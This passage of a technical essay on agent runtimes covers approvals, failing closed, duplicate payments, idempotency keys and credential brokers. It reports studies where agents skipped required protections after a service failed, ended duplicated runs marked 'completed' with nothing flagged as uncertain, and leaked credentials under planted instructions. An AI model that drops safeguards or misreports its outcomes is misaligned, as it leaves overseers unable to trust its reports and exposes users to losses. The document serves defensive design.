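The policy check uses current facts because the pause may have been long. LangChain likewise recommends rereading prices, stock and policy before acting. If the approval is recorded in an outside system, LangChain advises treating the resume message only as a sign that the operator has returned. The runtime should then look up the decision in that system and pause again if it is still pending.

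### When nobody answers

A runtime must never treat a missing answer as approval. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows a simple way to ensure this. The workflow waits for a decision that identifies the pending request. If none arrives within the time limit, the workflow ends with a timeout result without executing the action. The timer survives restarts, so a crash cannot extend the deadline.

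LangGraph and Genkit also do nothing until somebody answers, but their approval requests don't expire by default, so somebody can approve one six months later. Developers who use them for payments should add an expiry time.

A runtime also needs a rule for resuming when only some questions have been answered. The unratified draft of version 1.0 of AG-UI, a protocol between agents and user interfaces, requires a resuming application to address every open question. The application can answer a question or explicitly abandon it, but if it leaves one out, the whole request is rejected before the run starts. Once a question has expired, the application can only abandon it.

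The draft also forbids an agent from reporting a paused run as a success. In some systems the two are easy to confuse. Genkit, for instance, saves a paused turn with the status `completed` and records the interruption in a separate field, the finish reason. An accounting program that read only the status could list invoice 4417 as handled while the payment was still pending.

### How ADR-132 repaired an approval path

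TYPO3's ADR-132 also describes how the project fixed the two faults mentioned earlier, the missing approval records and the interface that didn't check which turn the reviewer had seen. A turn here is the set of tool calls waiting for one decision.

Even the interface that compared the reviewed turn with the saved state did so too early, before claiming the run. Suppose two colleagues approve the payment for invoice 4417 and both approvals pass the check. The first approval claims the run, the agent pays, and the run pauses again to ask about cancelling an order. The second approval could then claim the run and be applied to the cancellation.

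The repair moved the comparison into the one component that claims runs, and both interfaces now send it the digest of the turn they displayed. The component claims the run, reads the state again and applies two gates:

1. The decision must carry the digest of the current turn. The runtime refuses a missing digest as well as a wrong one.
2. If the runtime cannot store the approval record, it doesn't execute a turn that contains a write. It counts unknown tools and unreadable calls as writes.

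After a refusal at either gate, the run goes back to waiting and the operator can review the current turn. If the runtime can't return the run to waiting, it ends the run, because a run marked active with no worker would be invisible to operators and the clean-up process.

The runtime also tries to read the saved state before the claim. If the data is already corrupt, the runtime can then refuse to resume and leave the data in place for an operator to repair. After the claim, it would have to end the run and delete the data.

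ADR-132 makes two exceptions to failing closed. Read-only turns continue when the audit record fails, because they change nothing. A denial also goes through without a record, since refusing it would leave the dangerous call open for someone else to approve. Both exceptions seem reasonable for this runtime, though a company that treats reading bank records as sensitive might want a stored record of reads too.

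Even with the repair, one decision still covers the whole turn, so an approver cannot accept the payment but reject an email. Neither gate checks an expiry time or whether the policy has changed. ADR-132 is a design record and reports no test results.

### The cost of refusing

Each required check adds a service whose failure can stop the payment. Suppose resumption depends on five services, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently. All five are available 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% of the time, so about one payment in 200 stalls. An attacker who can overload any one of the five can stop all payments.

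This tradeoff is worthwhile for most payments. A stalled €200 invoice usually costs a late fee at worst, while a payment to a forger may be impossible to recover. But for an agent that shuts down overheating equipment, doing nothing is also dangerous. Its runtime needs a safe default action that it can take without approval.

If the approval service is down on the day invoice 4417 is due, somebody will ask for an emergency override that switches the approval check off. Switching it off for all payments would let the agent pay anyone until somebody remembered to switch it back on, and would give attackers a reason to cause outages.

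A narrower override lets a named person authorise one exact payment. The authorisation expires quickly and is recorded in a separate store, and the agent must not be able to invoke the override. For a single invoice, it's even simpler for an employee to pay through the bank's website. When the run resumes, the agent's request should then fail the policy check because the invoice is no longer unpaid.

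Operators can reduce the pressure to bypass a check by reporting why a run stalled. A message such as "The audit log is unavailable" identifies a problem to fix, whereas "denied" alone can lead people to look for a way around the check.

### What the model does after a refusal

When the runtime refuses a call, it usually reports the refusal to the model. In the OpenAI SDK, the application can write the rejection text for each call, and OpenAI describes default text for calls where the application doesn't. The model treats this text like any other tool result when it plans its next step. If `pay_supplier` fails because a check is unavailable, the model may look for another tool that can pay the supplier.

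Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour in *The Detour Is the Danger*. They gave seven language models tasks with required protections, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before a database query. Then they made some services fail. An attacker could cause such a failure without touching the agent, for example by using up a request quota that the scanning service shares with another application.

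The study covered 756 runs. When the protection service failed, the agent dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) when the faults were random. Part of the difference is because random faults hit the protection service less often. The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where it dropped the protection, so a test that checked only the result would have missed the problem.

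Even when every service worked, agents skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%). GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades after a fault, but only because it so often skipped the protection from the start (in 25 of 36 runs). DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36. Five of the seven models belong to series from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In a further 1,296 runs with four models, it made little difference whether the failed service reported an explicit failure, an incomplete result or an unknown one. In 68 runs, the agent continued without protection after a signature check confirmed that the protection was missing.

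### How ARGUS keeps the requirement attached to the effect

Ma and colleagues built ARGUS to let agents recover without dropping protections. It attaches each security requirement, called an obligation, to an effect rather than to a tool or a planned sequence of steps. For the payment, the obligation might be that someone must verify the account before any money leaves. The obligation would still apply if the agent switched from `pay_supplier` to another payment tool.

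ARGUS works out the outstanding obligations for a proposed action as

U = {o ∈ O(P, a, s) : o has no valid evidence in E for state s}.

Here P is the host's list of rules, a is the action, s is the current state and E is the evidence so far. Each piece of evidence belongs to a particular resource; for example, a document scan counts only for the same content and destination. If the scanner fails after the upload has been authorised, ARGUS keeps the authorisation and marks the scan as outstanding.

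The agent can then propose another way to finish the task. ARGUS rehearses the plan on a copy of the files and evidence. For a database query, it instead checks the structure and permissions without running the query. It accepts an alternative that gives the same protection, such as an ordinary file copy in place of a failed backup service, but rejects one that makes the copy only after changing the file. ARGUS gives an accepted plan an identifier that works once and only for the state it checked. During execution, it checks the obligations again before each effect, including effects of tool calls outside the plan.

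The main evaluation used four models and 864 runs across three settings: no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with trusted guidance on how to recover. All 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with either form of blocking. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly placed gate should achieve this. The result doesn't show that a real deployment would cover every route.

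Failing closed can leave tasks unfinished, and recovery guidance helped some models complete more of them. When the protection service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. With recovery guidance, it safely completed 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus improved less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already did nearly as well as possible with blocking alone. The runtime accepted only 23 plans across the experiment, so most of the improvement probably came from the guidance rather than from rehearsing plans.

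Ma and colleagues also tested changes of authority between planning and execution, in 448 scripted cases that included payments on a local ledger. Half ran on a basic version of ARGUS and half on a version that checks the current authorisation with the host before each effect. Each version was tested on 112 cases in which the authorisation had changed, was no longer valid, or could not be confirmed because the service that confirms it was unavailable. The basic version stopped none of these operations, while the version with the check stopped all 112. Legitimate recovery still worked with the check in all 16 cases where the authorisation remained valid.

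A script chose the steps in these cases, so they don't show how a language model would try to recover a failed payment. Like CommitGate, ARGUS protects only the operations that pass through it and enforces only the requirements someone has listed.

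## Crashes, retries and repeated effects

Suppose every check on the €200 payment for invoice 4417 has passed. The runtime sends the instruction and the bank accepts it, but the runtime crashes before recording the reply. After a restart, the latest checkpoint still lists the payment as unsent.

The checkpoint would look the same if the runtime had crashed just before sending the instruction, so the runtime's own records don't show whether the supplier has the money. A timeout creates the same doubt without a crash, because the runtime gets no answer whether the request or the reply was lost. This is usually called an ambiguous outcome.

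### Retrying, stopping and checking

A runtime can handle this doubt in three standard ways. Under at-most-once execution, it never repeats an instruction, so the supplier may get nothing. Under at-least-once execution, it repeats the instruction until it gets a reply, so the supplier may get €400. Under effectively-once execution, it also repeats the instruction, but the bank recognises the repeats and pays only once. The bank can recognise them by an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt. Many authors call this exactly-once execution, although the instruction may arrive several times.

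Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out the results for three situations that look identical to the runtime. Applied to invoice 4417, the number of payments is:

| After the crash, the runtime | The first attempt failed for good | The bank is still processing it | The bank has paid, but its list doesn't show it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| retries without the original key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
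| retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under their rule, a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that repeating the request has no further effect, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later.

Checking the account often doesn't establish the second condition. The runtime might send the payment at 10:00, get a timeout, find nothing in the bank's list at 10:01 and send it again. If the first instruction is still queued and goes through at 10:02, the supplier gets paid twice.

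Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of careful checking removes this problem. Suppose a service doesn't support keys, and a recovery policy always completes the payment within time T if the first attempt never executes. Let λ be the delay before a payment appears in the bank's list. If the first attempt actually executes after a delay δ, then

δ > T + λ implies two payments.

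Until the first payment becomes visible, the policy receives the same evidence as if the payment had never happened, so it sends the same retry. Few services document a limit on how long an instruction can take, but if the bank guarantees that none takes longer than Δ, the runtime can safely wait Δ + λ and then check for the payment.

### How a key settles the payment

With an idempotency key, the recovery goes like this:

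1. Before the first attempt, the runtime generates a key and saves it with the approved payment.
2. It sends the key along with the instruction.
3. The bank stores the key together with the payment's result.
4. After the crash, the runtime loads the saved key and sends the same instruction again.
5. If the bank has already processed that key, it returns the original result. If not, it makes the payment now.

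Li proves that repeating a request with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one effect, provided the service executes each key at most once. This holds even if the first request is still in progress, so the runtime does not need to know whether the request took effect before the crash.

Some designs compute the idempotency key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identity, the action type, the content and a time bucket. Saving the key for retries is safer than recomputing it, because the time bucket can change between attempts. If buckets last an hour, a payment sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 gets two different keys unless the runtime saved the first one.

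After a crash, a runtime also has to use the key to check whether the action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected faults into an agent runtime that kept a ledger of its actions, sent a stable key with each one and checked the outcome at the target after a crash. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, this runtime never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. Without the check at the target, the runtime still repeated no effects, but in all 100 trials where the crash followed the effect, it couldn't determine whether it had acted.

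The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. The trials reused 24 constructed cases on a test target, so they are better evidence of how the parts work than of how often real payments would fail.

### When the model writes a new payment reference

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the retry carries the same key. If an agent framework lets the model generate the payment reference that serves as the key, a retry can carry a different one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could cause a double payment. The agent generates a reference and the bank makes the payment. Another service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it calls the bank again with a new reference. The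 bank finds no match and pays again, and both payments look legitimate in its records.

Ordinary software often avoids this because it resends the same request after a restart. A language model generates the request again, and rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even with random sampling turned off.

In March 2026, Zheng and colleagues collected reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks and found that none enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls.

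| Framework | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | tools run again on resumption |
| OpenClaw | 6 | a repeated notification triggers duplicate processing |
| CrewAI | 5 | a group of agents runs twice and resends emails |
| Claude Code | 5 | a tool runs again after approval |
| Google ADK | 4 | rewinding leaves outside changes in place |
| Cursor | 4 | undo also reverts other agents' work |
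| AutoGen | 3 | the first step runs twice |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 3 | repeated function calls |
| n8n | 3 | a retry repeats a charge |
| LiveKit | 2 | tools run twice |
| OpenHands | 1 | parallel agents repeat commits |
| Vercel AI | 1 | repeated tool calls |

The counts can't be used to rank the frameworks because popular frameworks attract more reports. The reports also cover different faults, some of which vendors may have since fixed.

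To test the payment accident, the researchers used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected duplicate payments by their reference. All ten runs that were restored from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten uninterrupted runs did. A restored checkpoint can also contain a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In two trials, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

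ACRFence, the proposed remedy, is a proxy between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring fields that normally vary, such as request identifiers. If the new call means the same as an old one, the proxy returns the recorded reply without repeating the call. If a payment's amount or recipient differs, the proxy blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. If the call would reuse a spent credential, the proxy notifies the agent beforehand.

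Zheng and colleagues tested the failure but haven't built or tested ACRFence. The model that compares payments could mistake a new payment for an old one, or the reverse. A crash before the bank replies would leave a log entry with no reply, and their description doesn't cover that case.

For a payment that the runtime has already stored, a simpler solution is for the runtime to choose the key and never let the model replace it. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna's choice of key depended on how the prompt labelled a second, invalid key. The model retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time, but the test covered only four software tasks.

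A saved idempotency key doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the runtime doesn't connect the new call with the original payment. If the checkpoint predates the model's original proposal, the restored run produces what looks like a new call, and the runtime would give it a new key. The runtime therefore needs a record outside the checkpoint that identifies the payment by what the approver agreed to.

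### Why single-use tokens can authorise two payments

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a record. Suppose the approver confirms one payment of €200, and an authorisation service issues a single-use token. The agent uses the token and the bank pays, but the reply is lost, so the agent asks for authorisation again. If the service has recorded only that the first token was used, it can issue a second token for the same confirmation. The agent can then use that token to pay again, bringing the total to €400.

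Their system, CapLease, limits the authorisation itself. It defines an authorisation as

α = (σ, e, b).

Here σ is the action, including the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target. The confirmation event e is the approver's decision, and the budget b is the number of executions that decision allows. The server stores these in a durable ledger with the number of uses remaining, and allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation. A repeated request therefore returns the existing record instead of creating a new budget.

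For invoice 4417, b is 1, and the one permitted use passes through three states:

- **Issued:** the agent may use the authorisation.
- **Prepared:** in one atomic step, the ledger has admitted the payment and assigned it a fixed idempotency key.
- **Committed:** the bank has returned a receipt with that key.

If the runtime crashes after the preparation step, it finds the payment in the prepared state and sends it again with the same key. It doesn't need a new token or a new approval.

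The guarantee is a chain of inequalities:

effects ≤ admitted executions ≤ issued uses ≤ b.

The ledger enforces the last two. The first holds only if the bank honours the key, because the ledger and the bank generally cannot update their records in one atomic step.

Researchers tested how often agents repeat high-risk actions when the outcome is uncertain, using 282 such actions and models from three families. In 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent call again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 46% after a timeout. A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new token for each of these repeated calls.

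The researchers also built a server ledger to determine whether the token format matters.

| | CapLease | Server ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on the server | action, confirmation, remaining budget | the same |
| Given to the component that makes the call | an authenticated description of the authorisation | an authenticated reference to the stored record |
| Fresh authorisations for a spent budget | 0 of 282 | 0 of 282 |
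| Repeated effects after a crash, if the service honours keys | 0 of 282 | 0 of 282 |

The protection therefore comes from the stored state. CapLease's description may be convenient when separate components need to read the limits, but a company with one authorisation service could use an ordinary database.

CapLease assumes that its ledger never reverts to an older copy, which could restore a spent budget. The service must also recognise when two differently written calls request the same payment. In a test with 324 pairs, tool-specific rules reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%. Finally, the confirmation must keep its identity, because if the restored run asks the approver again, CapLease treats a second "yes" as permission for another payment. The approval card should therefore show any earlier attempt whose outcome is unknown.

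### Does a better model or runtime solve the problem?

Li tested how much the outcome of a fault depends on the model, the runtime and the service. The benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. It injects 12 kinds of fault, such as timeouts before or after the effect, requests that execute late, and a network that delivers one request twice. A ledger records every effect, so no language model has to judge the results. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models.

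For each required effect j, let xⱼ be the number of times it happened and ℓⱼ the number still in place at the end. The task succeeds if every ℓⱼ reaches its required number and nothing unrelated is damaged. Exactly-once success also requires that no xⱼ exceeds its required number. A double payment that the agent later refunds still counts as a duplicate, because the money left the account twice.

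When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the effect in 0.5% of episodes, since they usually checked before retrying. Their duplicate rate was 56% when the original request executed late and 74% when the network delivered the request twice. With double delivery, the agent gets no error, so nothing prompts it to check.

The next table covers four models under different recovery conditions. Each cell gives the rate of exactly-once success, with the rate of duplicates in brackets. In the automatic-retry condition, software below the model repeats failed requests up to three times without notifying the model. The state oracle is an idealised guard that has complete information about what has happened so far. The outcome oracle also has information about which pending requests will still execute.

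| Model | Ordinary | Automatic retry | State oracle | Outcome oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% (20%) | 51% (49%) | 82% (18%) | 88% (12%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% (23%) | 51% (49%) | 82% (18%) | 88% (12%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% (26%) | 51% (49%) | 81% (19%) | 88% (12%) |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% (40%) | 48% (52%) | 74% (24%) | 83% (15%) |

Automatic retries did the most harm, making the strong models nearly as unreliable as the weak one. Many software libraries retry by default, so this is the first setting to check when connecting `pay_supplier` to a bank. Some duplicates remained even with the outcome oracle, nearly all because the network delivered a request twice to a service without keys. No software on the agent's side can prevent this.

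Changing the services helped far more. When Li let every write accept a key, the agents used one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. With a guard that attached keys automatically, exactly-once success reached 99%. The agent repeated 432 late-executing requests under the original key, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1".

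Waiting was a good substitute only when delays were short and predictable. When requests executed after exactly 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% exactly-once success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Keys with the guard gave 94% in a minute and a half.

A misleading check could be worse than no check. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the keyless writes that they could look up, compared with 13% of the writes that they couldn't. They usually asked a human operator when they had no lookup, but trusted an empty result when they had one. With a guard described as checking before a retry, GPT-6 Sol also asked the operator less often, and its duplication rate after late execution rose from 50% to 71%.

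The agents rarely reported what had gone wrong. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent ended 90% of these with the status "completed". In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so an accounts clerk who read only the final report would have no reason to look for a second payment.

Three production coding agents, Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, had almost the same duplicate rates as a minimal loop running the same models. Because Li injected the faults, these figures don't show how often duplicates occur in normal use. The task instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once, and duplicates became more common without that instruction, especially with weaker models.

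### Harm that isn't a repeated call

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied failures that occurred without injected faults, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs that operate simulated apps. Such a program might add an item to a shopping cart, save an address and then fail while placing the order. The first two changes remain, and the agent writes a new program to continue.

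In a random sample of 200 such failures, the database confirmed that some changes had taken effect in 145, and the outcome was clear in 143. In 30 of those 143, the agent did something harmful while recovering, and the harm remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the estimated rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

Twenty of the 30 recoveries repeated an effect. Four destroyed existing data, for instance by emptying a cart the user had filled before the run. The other six made a new but wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. An automatic search for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the whole sample but only 41% of all harm.

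Keys have the same limitation. By the researchers' analysis, a runtime that identified each call by its content and refused repeats would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared calls, but in none of the six with a wrong new change. It would also have treated legitimate writes as repeats in 30 episodes, for example when an agent had to put the same product back into a cart it had cleared. The second of two identical instalments owed to a supplier would also look like a repeat, so content alone cannot serve as the key.

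Letting the model label its operations didn't help either. In a 17-episode pilot, the one small model tested kept giving new identifiers to the same operation. The paper also cites an earlier study, Rubicon, in which keys changed in 29 of 66 recoveries.

The one-in-four estimate may not apply to current agents. One configuration of the small model gpt-oss-20b supplied 77 of the 143 cases, nearly all the confirmed failures involved the shopping app, and language models did most of the labelling. The failure also may not have caused all the harm, since an agent can order the wrong product without it. For invoice 4417, these results are a reason to repeat the full permission check on any new payment proposed during recovery, even if it doesn't resemble an earlier one.

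### Compensating for a completed payment

If the supplier has already received €400, the company needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets a completed one. In this case, it would be a refund. The saga pattern, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, divides a long task into steps and pairs each in advance with a compensating step. If the task fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed work in reverse order. SagaLLM, an agent system from 2025, has a language model prepare the compensating steps when it builds the workflow.

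In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), ordinary software keeps the log and runs the compensating steps, so recovery doesn't depend on the model's reasoning at that moment. If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects, because raising an error would interrupt harmless actions such as printing. This is a bad default for payments, because RAC would treat `pay_supplier` as harmless if the bank's interface had no refund function.

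Some effects can't be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sent email, and adds that compensation gets harder when several agents' actions overlap. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), the tool hints in the Model Context Protocol can mark a tool as destructive, but they don't specify which action reverses its effect, who may take that action, what it costs or how long it remains possible.

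Compensation also doesn't resolve an ambiguous outcome. The company has to know that both payments went through before it requests a refund, and that request can itself time out. The runtime should give each compensating action its own key and approval.

### What the bank has to supply

The runtime can record the payment before sending it, keep the same key across restarts and track how many executions the approver allowed. The bank must recognise the key and make only one payment for it. If the bank made the payment and stored the key in separate steps, a crash between them could leave a payment with no key on record, and the bank would pay again on the next retry.

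The bank also has to keep the key long enough to recognise a late retry. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* states that version 1 of the payment company's interface can delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, after which the same key creates a new request. Stripe also rejects a reused key if the request's details have changed. If the runtime crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday, repeating the payment under its old key could therefore pay the supplier twice. The runtime should store the time of the first attempt and stop retrying before the key expires. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* also recommends this, and tells developers to then find out another way whether the request succeeded.

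That requires a reliable lookup that can tell a payment still in progress from one that will never happen. If the company runs its own payment service, that service could instead pay invoice 4417 only if it is still unpaid. In Xu's tests, even the simplest runtimes never repeated a status change when the target allowed it only from a particular earlier status.

Many services offer none of this. In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the 11 kinds of write that needed a key accepted one, and Li thinks many real services are worse. The web has no finished standard for keys either. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one, but it was still an Internet-Draft in October.

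If the bank doesn't support keys, cannot say for certain what happened to a payment and sets no limit on processing time, no runtime can guarantee that the supplier gets paid exactly once. After a crash, the runtime should not send the payment again until an employee has confirmed with the bank whether the first €200 went out.

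## Keeping credentials away from the agent

The bank makes the payment for invoice 4417 only if the request includes proof that it comes from the company. This proof is often a bearer token, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. An agent that holds the token can leak it, and whoever receives it can send payment instructions straight to the bank, bypassing the runtime's approvals and spending limits.

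A credential broker keeps an access token outside the agent's environment and attaches it only to permitted requests, so the agent cannot reveal the token. The agent may still be able to misuse the token through the broker.

### How secrets reach an agent

Developers often supply a token in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The commands an agent runs usually inherit these variables. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that environment variables hold several services' secrets in one place, and that reading them does not appear in file access logs. In the tests for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the test software left four vendors' API keys in every coding agent's environment. In one run, the agent OpenCode listed its environment variables and printed all four keys.

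Secrets also end up in files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found them in shell start-up scripts, in project settings and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read. Loading a token from a protected file just before use helps only partly, because other code in the same process can read it from memory. Passing the token to another program on the command line may expose it to every process on the machine.

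Some users paste a key into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces where copies of the key can end up: the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages. The key can reach all of these places before the agent sends a request.

Tool results can spread a secret further. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test scenario in which an agent reads credentials to fix a database connection, and the credentials stay in the model's context. When the user later asks for a document with the database's address, the agent copies the live credentials into it. In another scenario, a second agent starts in the same workspace, reads the saved state and inherits credentials from somebody else's task.

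### How common leaks are

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for credential leaks in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They narrowed these to 3,156 candidates with automatic searches, then ran the candidates in containers with Claude Code and fake credentials, each with a unique marker so that a leak could be traced to its skill. They ran every candidate three times on its advertised task and three times with a planted instruction in the material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

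In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed problems. Of these skills, 437 were careless and 83 were malicious. About half the sample contained no credential-related keywords. Among the 8,679 skills that contained them, 6% had confirmed problems.

Most of the careless leaks happened because developers printed a token to check that their program worked and forgot to remove the line. On an ordinary computer the output appears on the developer's screen, but agent frameworks feed it to the model. Printed and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 separate problems in the careless skills (73.5%).

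Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal use. This is hard to reconcile with their classification, in which 237 of the skills leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and leaked reliably only with the planted instruction.

Searches without test runs are less dependable. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 MCP servers and checked a sample of the findings by hand. Only 16 of 42 findings of insecure secret handling were real. There is also little evidence about ordinary working conditions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leakage in realistic software development.

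### One payment request through a broker

Suppose the agent's sandbox contains a placeholder where the bank token would normally be. The payment then goes like this:

1. The agent's payment program puts the placeholder in the request's `Authorization` header, as it would a real token.
2. The network sends the request to the broker and blocks every other route out of the sandbox.
3. The broker works out which run the request belongs to.
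4. It checks the destination and the operation.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real token.
6. It sends the request to the bank over an encrypted connection.
7. It removes any copy of the token from the bank's reply and returns the rest to the agent.

```
Agent to broker:   POST https://api.bank.example/payments
                   Authorization: Bearer BANK-PLACEHOLDER

Broker to bank:    POST https://api.bank.example/payments
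                   Authorization: Bearer (the real token)
```

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes much the same sequence for Agent Vault, the company's open-source broker. Agent Vault redirects traffic with `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable that specifies the proxy programs should use. A program can ignore it, so the network must also enforce the route.

An agent that bypasses the broker doesn't obtain the token. In ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial with a working example, the agent can reach a test service directly, but the service rejects the request because it carries no token. The open route is still dangerous because the agent could use a similar one to send the invoice archive to a stranger. ZenML recommends putting the agent on its own network, with rules for outgoing traffic, and making the service reachable only from the proxy.

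Brokers identify the run in different ways. ZenML's example gives each run a separate token that works only at the proxy. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source agent platform, issues each agent a certificate when it starts. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that gets the identity of the connecting process from the operating system, so the agent cannot simply claim to be another process.

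Docker Sandboxes isolate coding agents on a developer's computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, as of 3 December 2026, a proxy outside the sandbox looks up the credential and overwrites the request's authentication header. For custom secrets that users define, the proxy replaces a placeholder with the secret, but only in chosen headers. In May 2026, Docker's *Credentials* described an earlier version that replaced the placeholder anywhere in the request.

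Replacing placeholders only in request headers is safer because agents often build the request body from the material they are working on, as Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* (26 November 2026) explains. A token inserted in the body could end up in a payment reference, for example, where other people can read it. Anthropic's vaults replace placeholders in both headers and body unless the developer restricts them.

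Docker's proxy also filters the replies to requests in which it inserted a custom secret. It masks the secret in its original form and in several common encodings, and it refuses partial replies. Docker warns that the filter cannot catch everything. For instance, it misses a secret that the service splits across two fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages.

### Encryption, redirects and new tokens

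A broker can change a header only if it can read the request. HTTPS normally prevents this, so the broker has to intercept TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. The broker presents its own certificate for the bank's address to the agent's program, which accepts it because the operator has configured the sandbox to trust the broker's certificates. The broker then decrypts the request, inserts the token and opens a second encrypted connection to the bank.

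The agent's program can no longer check the bank's real certificate, so the broker must check it. Otherwise, an impostor could collect the token. Interception also breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate, and it lets the broker read all the traffic. Docker inserts credentials only into HTTPS requests and forwards plain HTTP requests without them.

A service can redirect the client to another address, and a broker that follows the redirect with the token attached might send the token to a server nobody has approved. The broker should treat the redirect as a new request, which starts again with the placeholder and goes through every check.

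A similar risk arises when a service directs clients to log in at a separate server, as registries, which store software images, often do. Docker's proxy sends registry credentials only to the registry's own host, to certain built-in login servers, or to an address the user has listed. The host and path must match the listed address exactly, so the proxy refuses an address with an extra slash at the end.

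Many access tokens expire, and a client uses a second secret, the refresh token, to get new ones. If a program in the sandbox refreshes a token, the new token arrives inside the sandbox. Anthropic can instead refresh tokens for MCP servers itself. It sends the refresh token only to the address the developer set when creating the credential, and nobody can change that address later.

When a program reads a secret from an environment variable, it sees a placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the real secret only in outgoing requests. Responses are not masked, so a program that uses the secret to fetch a session token receives the real token. Anthropic advises developers to fetch the session token themselves and store it in the vault. Docker can handle the exchange outside the sandbox, but a kit (a package that configures a sandbox) can turn this protection off and receive the real token.

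### Running the tool elsewhere or handing over a short-lived token

Placeholders don't work for programs that calculate with the secret. For example, clients of Amazon's cloud sign each request with a key instead of sending the key, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. For these programs, the whole tool can run outside the sandbox. The agent sends only the `pay_supplier` call, and a separate program that has the key builds, signs and sends the request to the bank.

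*Scaling Managed Agents* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes how the company keeps credentials away from its hosted agents. In the original design, Claude's generated code ran in the same container as the credentials, so a planted instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then separated the sandbox from the software that runs the model's loop, and put the tokens for MCP tools in a vault outside both. Claude calls these tools through a proxy, which receives a token for the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call.

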